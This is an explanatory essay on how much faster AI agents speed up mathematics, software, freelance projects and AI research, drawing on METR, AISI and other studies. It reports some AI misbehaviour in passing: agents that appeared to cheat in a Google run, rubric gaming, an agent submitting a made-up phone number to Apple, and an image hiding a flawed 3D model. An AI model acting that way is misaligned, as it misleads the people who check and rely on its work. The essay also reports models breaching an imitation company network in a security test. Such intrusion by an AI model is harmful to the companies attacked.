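In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. People took decades and thousands of pages to classify the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and no single mathematician can fully absorb that proof. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

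The medallists' objection matters for speed because understanding may now be the bottleneck. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he is sure that some will prove useful once the relevant mathematicians understand the ideas in them. He also mentions the possibility of leaving the understanding to AI. If that worked, the delay might be much shorter, but it would not help mathematicians who want to understand the ideas themselves.

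### Breaking into a model company

A successful cyberattack has its effect whether or not anyone understands it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, imitation computer networks built for practice attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI planted a way in on earlier ranges, but not on this one.

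The models had to gain administrator control of the research systems and prove it by recovering a specific secret, which is as easy to check as a password. The institute gave them no other instructions. The table combines figures from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
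|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two Astra models had an exact goal, but reaching it took research. They invented new techniques and built some of their own tools. An intruder with that much control of a real company could steal its work or shut down its systems, and an AI could do this kind of damage without being good at running a business.

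The conditions favoured the models. The network was small and had no real users. It ran automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems were there to notice an intruder and respond. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

The test's lack of defenders matters most when judging speed. An attack that starts at 6 p.m. and takes 15.4 hours ends just before 9:30 the next morning. A company whose security staff go home at night might discover it too late, while one that monitors its network around the clock would have many hours to stop it. We can't tell from the test how the models would do against defenders, with or without AI of their own.

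The successful attacks needed much more computation than a typical October proof. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would take a person almost two working years to read, though models often process the same text repeatedly. Speed alone wasn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind OpenAI's Ultrafast service, failed every time, and a faster version would only have failed sooner unless Sol was close to succeeding when it stopped.

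So far, faster discovery of security flaws hasn't led to an equal increase in known attacks. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that databases of flaws that attackers are known to have used are growing much more slowly than databases of all known flaws. Attackers may need more than a flaw, such as a way to profit from it. The databases of used flaws also leave out attacks nobody has noticed, so the gap may partly reflect slow detection.

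### Turning open-ended work into checkable parts

People can sometimes make open-ended work checkable by breaking it up. Suppose a town wants a good new park. Tests can reject designs that cost too much or have paths too steep for wheelchairs. A rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each, can score the shade, planting and seating. A simulator can show where visitors would crowd together on the paths. A fast AI could then draw 10,000 designs overnight and keep the ones that pass.

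The town wanted a park that people would enjoy, and none of these checks measures that directly. Some dull designs will pass. If *g* is the share of all designs that are good, and the checks pass every good design and a share *f* of the bad ones, then

share of passing designs that are good = *g* / (*g* + *f*(1 − *g*))

| Good designs among all attempts | Checks pass 10% of bad designs | Checks pass 1% | Checks pass 0.01% |
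|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

The number of designs doesn't appear in the formula. An AI that worked ten times faster would give the town ten times as many park designs to choose from, but the same proportion would be good. The harder the task, the more accurate the checks have to be. Lean accepts almost no false proofs, so it remains reliable even when nearly every attempt fails.

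Imperfect checks can still save a lot of work. If 100 of 10,000 park designs are good, and the checks pass all of those and 1% of the bad ones, 100 good designs and 99 bad ones get through. Residents would then have to look at only 199 designs to judge what the rubric missed.

However, checks can get worse with use. An AI trained against a rubric learns what scores well, which may not be what the town wanted. If the rubric rewards seating, later designs may be full of benches that nobody would choose to sit on. The town could add a rule about benches, but the AI might then find another weakness in the rubric, and someone has to spend time writing each new rule.

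Writing good checks can take far longer than passing them. The UK institute spent five months designing, building and securing its range, and Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run completed it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. Mathematicians face a similar shortage of good problems. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can invent endless open questions, such as the value of some very distant digit of pi, but that very few would teach us anything.

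## Whether speed carries over to software and freelance projects

Writing software resembles proving a theorem in Lean in that a computer can check part of the work immediately. Programmers write tests, small programs that run new code and compare its results with the right answers. A test for an online shop might buy three items at £4 each and confirm that the total is £12. An agent can run hundreds of such tests in minutes, fix whatever fails and try again.

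Software can pass all its tests and still be useless. No quick test can reveal whether its users wanted something else, or whether code that works today will be very hard to change next year.

### From request to release

Suppose a theatre's customers ask for a way to swap their tickets for another night. The table follows this request through a small software team. The times are invented but plausible.

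| Step | Without an agent | With an agent | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding the rules for swaps | 4 days | 4 days | Meetings with the box office and the accountant |
| Writing the code and its tests | 5 days | Half a day | The agent |
| Review by a colleague | 2 days | 2 days | The colleague's other work |
| Trial with a few customers | 3 days | 3 days | How often people swap tickets |
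| Total | 14 days | 9.5 days | |

The agent writes the code ten times faster, but the theatre gets its new feature only about 1.5 times faster, as Amdahl's law predicts. An agent could also help with the slow steps, for example by giving the box office a working version on the first morning, so that the manager notices a missing rule before the first meeting. Someone at the theatre would still have to decide whether a customer can swap a £20 seat for a £60 one.

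Other feedback comes much later. The theatre needs a season to learn whether swaps fill empty seats. A year after that, the card payment processor may change its system, and somebody will have to understand the swap code well enough to repair it.

### Trials with programmers

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, ran the best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent some time reading code they then threw away.

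The AI tools in that trial are long out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, AI reduced the time needed by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

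The true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in the study, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each by hand, and AI saves 4% of the time on each. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI would cut the total from 110 hours to about 88, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 4%.

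A blogger's reanalysis of the data somewhat supports this explanation. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates that AI made developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, so it might have sped up the tasks they held back even more.

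Agents also made tasks harder to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. A programmer who runs three agents at once might finish three tasks in the time of one, even if each task takes as long as before. A trial that times single tasks does not measure this gain. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

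### More code than finished software

Economists have studied whole companies to find out what happens after the code is written. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed work records from January 2021 to March 2026 for 700,000 people at 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all.

After a firm adopted agents, its programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests (sets of changes that colleagues review before adding them to the main program). But the number of tasks the firm completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks don't seem to have become bigger either.

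Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. Once firms had agents, programmers produced more code, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the changes.

A standard formula for queues shows how a modest increase in code can cause long delays. If a team can review μ pull requests a day and receives λ a day, and both arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from submission to approval is

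1 / (μ − λ) days

A team that can review ten code changes a day and receives eight takes half a day on average to finish each one, including the wait. If agents increase the number it receives by 23%, to 9.84, the average rises to more than six days. In practice, programmers would stop writing code to help with the reviews, or reviewers would read less carefully, long before the delay grew that long. Either way, the team would lose some of what it had gained from the agents.

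Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a larger increase in finished software, though still much smaller than the increase in code. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI tools raised their coding activity by up to 180%, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software than developers without AI. App stores received more new releases, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Some of the extra apps may have been poor, but people also have limited time for good ones.

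These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that the work AI takes over is rarely the bottleneck, but they also suggest that there are some gains. The data from the 718 firms probably understate how much agents help their users, because each firm's average includes programmers who hardly used them.

Companies' own announcements often sound much more impressive. *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026), a German blog post, traces several of them to their sources. Amazon's claim to have saved 4,500 years of developers' work comes from a social media post by its chief executive, which Amazon developers publicly disputed. The 280,000 hours Morgan Stanley reported saving come from a tool that describes old code in English but writes no modern code. A threefold gain at Goldman Sachs was only an expectation. Thomas found stronger evidence that AI helps programmers,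 but none of it showed that teams delivered more software.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide for the same reason. In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of the changes that programmers saved on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to METR. A company that has AI write 90% of its code could release twice as much software as before, or the same amount.

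Some reviewers may already be coping with the extra code by checking it less. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents joined their projects, and 228 developers on projects with no visible agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so the arrival of an agent on a project can't explain the change. But the developers who worked with agents also tested more, and their pull request descriptions grew 77% longer.

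### An app that took 45 minutes and ten days

Experiments with whole projects show more directly where an agent has to wait. In CRUX #1, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple then took ten days to approve it, so an infinitely fast agent would have published the app only about 45 minutes sooner.

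People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, as the agent asked for help when it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it.

The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25 of that. The agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being prompted, it handed these checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

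Apple's review was slow, but it didn't catch everything. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, and a picture on its store page had obvious formatting errors. The agent had also given Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for a real one. The app may have spent much of the ten days waiting in a queue.

Fast agents could make that queue longer for everyone. The researchers warned Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because anyone could use the same method to submit many apps. But one approved app doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, and this one was very simple. The researchers also spent about eight hours preparing the agent's computer and accounts.

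### An operating system for $916

In May 2026, Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, using $916.92 worth of computing. Narayanan and several colleagues found that the prompt was "many thousands of lines" long. Google didn't say how many attempts it took to write the prompt, but a week of an engineer's time would have cost more than the computing.

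Google reported that nobody had corrected the agents during the final run, but it didn't define what would count as human help. In an earlier run, the agents had appeared to cheat, so the team added safeguards and started again. Many students write simple operating systems as coursework, and plenty of examples are online, but Google didn't check whether its agents had copied any. It also kept the prompt, the code and the record of the run private, so nobody outside the company could judge how good the system was.

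Narayanan and colleagues do accept the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They also praise Google for publishing the cost. The long prompt suggests that someone had already done much of the slow work, just as the theatre has to decide its rules for swaps before an agent can program them.

Large coding projects can be impressive but unfinished. Kapoor and colleagues discuss a project in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product well below the standard of a competent compiler engineer. The agents had used tests to check whether the compiler worked, but such tests are a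 poor measure of how easily other programmers could maintain it.

Agents also struggle with rules that exist only inside one company. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten programming tasks from businesses' private code, such as calculating taxes and producing correct bills. The top model in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts.

### Freelance projects with human judges

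The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance work, most of which no program can check. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. That is an average of $600 per project. The projects include architecture, graphic design, video, music and data analysis. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the median time a professional needed at 11.5 hours and the average at 28.9.

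The agent receives the same instructions and files that the client gave the freelancer. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and consider whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects in which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with later ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

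| Model | Results published | Projects at professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

In 13 months, the best score rose from the equivalent of six projects to 99. Better models account for only part of this rise, because by July agents also had better tools, bigger budgets and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. Still, the three July models all had these tools and a critic, and their scores ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, though Fable 5's budget was three times as large as the others'.

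The index scores the quality of an agent's work and gives no credit for finishing early. In the July tests, an agent could spend up to 24 hours on a project, more than twice as long as the typical professional needed. Speed can still help indirectly, because a faster agent has time for more rounds of criticism and revision, which the Center for AI Safety found useful.

The models' success rate stayed level or rose slightly on projects that took people longer. They needed only minutes for some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game as it runs.

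The rapid rise in scores is evidence that AI can improve quickly even where there is no easy, reliable way to check the work. The Center for AI Safety tried to build an automatic judge and adjusted it to match human judgments of older models. The judge then overestimated Opus 4.8's success rate by a factor of 2.3 and GPT-5.5's by 2.9. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and included an attractive picture from an image generator that hid the model's flaws. A judge had to open the 3D file to see them.

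This complicates the "growing chasm" that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described between verifiable and open-ended work. But the freelance projects are only partly open-ended, because the client has already decided what to buy. The tree-care company knew it wanted a cartoon of about a minute and had recorded the voice-over. An employee might first have to work out whether the company needed an advertisement.

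Tests on office work have been less favourable to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on some of the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models earned 65% of the available marks, though a report can earn most of its marks and still need a person to rewrite its conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested newer models and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

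### When people can stop checking

Even an agent that fails often can save time, provided its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a client gives each project to an agent first, checks the result, and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. The agent takes *a* hours, the check takes *c*, the freelancer takes *H*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. The average time per project is

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*

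The agent saves time only if *p* is greater than (*a* + *c*)/*H*. If the freelancer needs 11.5 hours, and the agent and the check each take an hour, the agent must succeed more than 17% of the time. The table shows the average number of hours at different success rates, including three from the Remote Labor Index.

| Agent's success rate | Agent takes one hour | Agent takes no time |
|---|---|---|
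| 2.5% | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| 15.8% | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| 41.3% | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 2.1 | 1.1 |

If an agent succeeds 41.3% of the time, making it infinitely fast saves one hour per project, while raising its success rate to 90% saves more than five. The same arithmetic may help explain METR's first trial, in which developers rejected most of the AI's suggestions after spending time reading them.

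As agents become more reliable, the total time falls and checking takes up a larger share of it. At 99% reliability, checking accounts for almost half of the 2.1 hours. So people who see human review as a lasting bottleneck can be right about its share of the work even while projects get much faster.

They can also point out that relying on AI may make people worse at reviewing. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 52 developers, in which those who had AI help scored lower on understanding. The exception was people who asked the AI for explanations instead of handing over the work. A programmer who doesn't understand a piece of code will take longer to review it or approve it anyway.

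Demirer and his co-authors, however, expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks they found, and a little help might be enough. The team that received 9.84 pull requests a day and could review ten took more than six days on average to approve each one. If an AI checked the code first and helped the team review twelve a day, the average would fall to less than half a day. But the AI would have to review well, and the problems with the automatic judge show that a model can overlook faults a person would see.

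Whether to check an agent's work depends on how much damage a missed mistake would do. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability *p*, a check takes *c* hours and would catch a failure, and an undetected failure does damage worth *D* hours of work. Checking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*D* is greater than *c*. If the agent is 99% reliable and a check takes an hour, the damage would have to exceed 100 hours of work.

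But somebody has to establish that the agent is 99% reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a hundred times, a company would have to check about 300 pieces of the agent's work and find no failures. A new model might fail in different ways, so the company would have to repeat the check for each one, and leading AI companies now release new models every few months.

Some work could go ahead without human review long before then. The theatre might let an agent change the colours on its ticket page without asking anyone, but still want two people to read any code that charges a customer's card.

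## Whether faster agents speed up AI research

Unlike improving a theatre's ticket page, helping to build a better AI model can improve later agents. The next agent may run on that model and do more of the work on the one after it. If faster agents speed up AI research, AI could soon get better at many other tasks too, including those where speed alone helps little.

AI research combines several kinds of work that move at very different speeds. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same text if it were trained on the easy pages first. The table gives rough times for testing an idea like this.

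| Step | Feedback time | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Months, until results show whether it was worth asking | Judgement |
| Writing the code | Seconds to hours | Programming and code review |
| Running experiments | Minutes for a tiny model, weeks or months for the largest | Chips |
| Interpreting the results | Hours for an obvious mistake, months to learn whether a finding holds in bigger models | Judgement, and chips for further tests |

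An agent's speed helps most with writing code, but it also affects which ideas people test. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that researchers at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. With AI, they try far more ideas. However, the extra experiments need chips, and some have to run on full-size models, because a change such as training on easy pages first might help a small model but not a large one.

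### From two hours to several days

In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering problems from AI research, such as making a piece of code run faster on a chip. A computer scores every solution. METR gave the problems to leading agents and to 61 human experts. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

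The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, which gave them a large early lead. They gained much less from the later hours, because they were worse at learning from what they had already tried.

Agents have since overcome much of this weakness on problems that a computer can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions tests in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weak models to train stronger ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that public models' AI R&D skills are also getting harder to measure.

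Agents can now use far more than 32 hours. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a run in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on one mathematical proof. That is up to 880,000 hours of agent time, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own experiment. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked, but they estimate a full review would take them months, and they don't yet know how much of the work is new.

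These were mostly theoretical subjects, where agents can make a lot of progress without a laboratory or thousands of chips. Checking the work became the bottleneck instead. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a similar finding from a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Among those whose work AI had sped up, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output. Many still saved time overall. For example, a scientist who saves ten hours a week and spends three of them checking still gains seven hours.

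### Six days on two open questions

Kirgis and colleagues, who include Kapoor and Narayanan, wanted to test the parts of AI research that a computer can't score. One option was to submit AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many. If each has a 10% chance of getting in by luck, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

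The researchers instead took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that works with tables could detect a change in the kind of data it was given. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

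The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand", and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the other paper, whose agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

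Slow thinking doesn't explain these failures. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. At the original five-day deadline, both agents rated their own papers below the standard for acceptance, so the researchers gave them another day. Both still finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and identified many of the faults that Africa and Nguyen later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of trying a different approach. A faster agent would have had even more unused time.

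The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty machines without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents didn't hide or misrepresent their data. They began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the results were disappointing, though often after tests too small to be conclusive.

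Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have undervalued a different approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failures, but companies have since released models that do far better than Opus 4.8 on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure is evidence only about one model on one date.

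Kirgis and colleagues also say that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. A company might improve its models a great deal by choosing a few good measures and having agents make thousands of small changes to raise the scores.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up research across a whole company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models.

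In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Because the scale includes both easy and hard tests, it can still measure progress after models get nearly everything right on a single benchmark. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees could use them.

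| Analysis | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| One-off jump, then a steadier rise | 1.63 |

The main estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the other assumptions in the second row fit the data about as well. The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader's reanalysis in which scores jump when Anthropic introduces its larger Mythos models and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's data rule out a jump with no lasting change in pace.

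The choice of starting period matters too. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive. But Epoch AI found that the best scores across the industry began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. METR's earlier period starts only a month before that, so progress during it was already fast by historical standards.

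METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

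Readers can't check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted evidence includes details of bottlenecks and estimates of progress in methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

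METR took no payment for the assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The result also surprised people who might have been expected to welcome it, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the slow-corporation thought experiment. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

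Small differences near a doubling matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

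METR's estimate is consistent with the two rejected papers because it applies to well-specified tasks. Epoch AI likewise warns that work which is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR also found that AI was not yet making highly significant independent contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's agents could therefore be doubling the company's pace by doing the engineering while people still choose most of the questions. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the finding significant because it suggests that AI is already helping people build better AI.

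### How much faster the researchers must be

If progress has doubled in speed, researchers must have sped up by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods, and AI has sped up only the search for better methods.

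Suppose better methods used to supply a share *m* of all progress. To double the total, researchers would have to find them

1 + 1/*m*

times as fast. If methods supplied half of all progress, that means three times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, it means 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, as in the square-root version of the economists' formula, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so progressing two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner and each new one takes more work.

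She compares this to each researcher living in a time bubble and getting ten days for every day outside. She doesn't think it is like giving every researcher nine colleagues, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done. If she is right, AI has given Anthropic's researchers something like the speed advantage of Bostrom's fast mind, though for now it is only tenfold instead of 10,000-fold.

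In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May 2026, it had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question wording. Programmers in METR's first trial had also believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The similarity between the two figures may therefore be a coincidence.

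By Amdahl's law, faster programming can explain a tenfold gain only if programming used to take at least 90% of a researcher's time. Either AI is also helping Anthropic's researchers choose and interpret experiments, or their true gain is less than tenfold.

### Whether more labour can make up for scarce chips

Cotra's estimate assumes that σ, the measure of how easily labour can replace computing power, is about one. Whitfill and Wu's data, as we saw, gave 2.58 if research depends on total computing power, and roughly zero if it depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models. Their formula can also be turned round to show how much labour a given speed-up would require. If chips grow no faster than before, finding methods *g* times as fast takes

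(2*g*^*r* − 1)^(1/*r*)

times as much labour, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ. At σ = 1, this becomes *g*².

| σ | Labour needed to find methods twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 4.6× | 14× |
| 1 | 4× | 9× |
| 2.58 | 3.2× | 5.8× |

The forecaster Tom Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if AI really has doubled the rate at which Anthropic finds better methods, σ can't be close to zero. He thinks a speed-up of about two times from extra labour rules out the strongest views about computing bottlenecks that he has seen economists endorse.

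A shortage of chips could still slow progress later, which Davidson always considered the most plausible version of the argument. At σ = 0.8, researchers could double their pace with 4.6 times as much labour, but they would need 34 times as much to quadruple it. No amount of labour could make them more than 16 times faster. Some methods may also work only in models larger than any that exist, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without more computing power.

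All of this depends on METR's estimate. If the true overall figure were 1.3, with the same 80% share for AI and half of past progress coming from methods, AI would have made the search for methods only about 1.5 times as fast. Tripling the labour would be enough for that even at σ = 0.5. Agents may also have made the chips go further, for example by stopping hopeless experiments early. In the formula, that would count as extra computing power rather than labour, so σ could be lower than the speed-up suggests.

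The redacted material may contain better evidence. METR saw how much computing power Anthropic used for different kinds of training and presumably knows better than outsiders how often researchers had to wait for chips.

### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

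This was a large change. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In his version of the group's model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 was under 4%.

One of the group's methods extends the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, and gives a date in the second half of 2027. Another extends the staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up, and gives mid-2028. A third keeps only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate, and half of these reach the milestone by February 2027.

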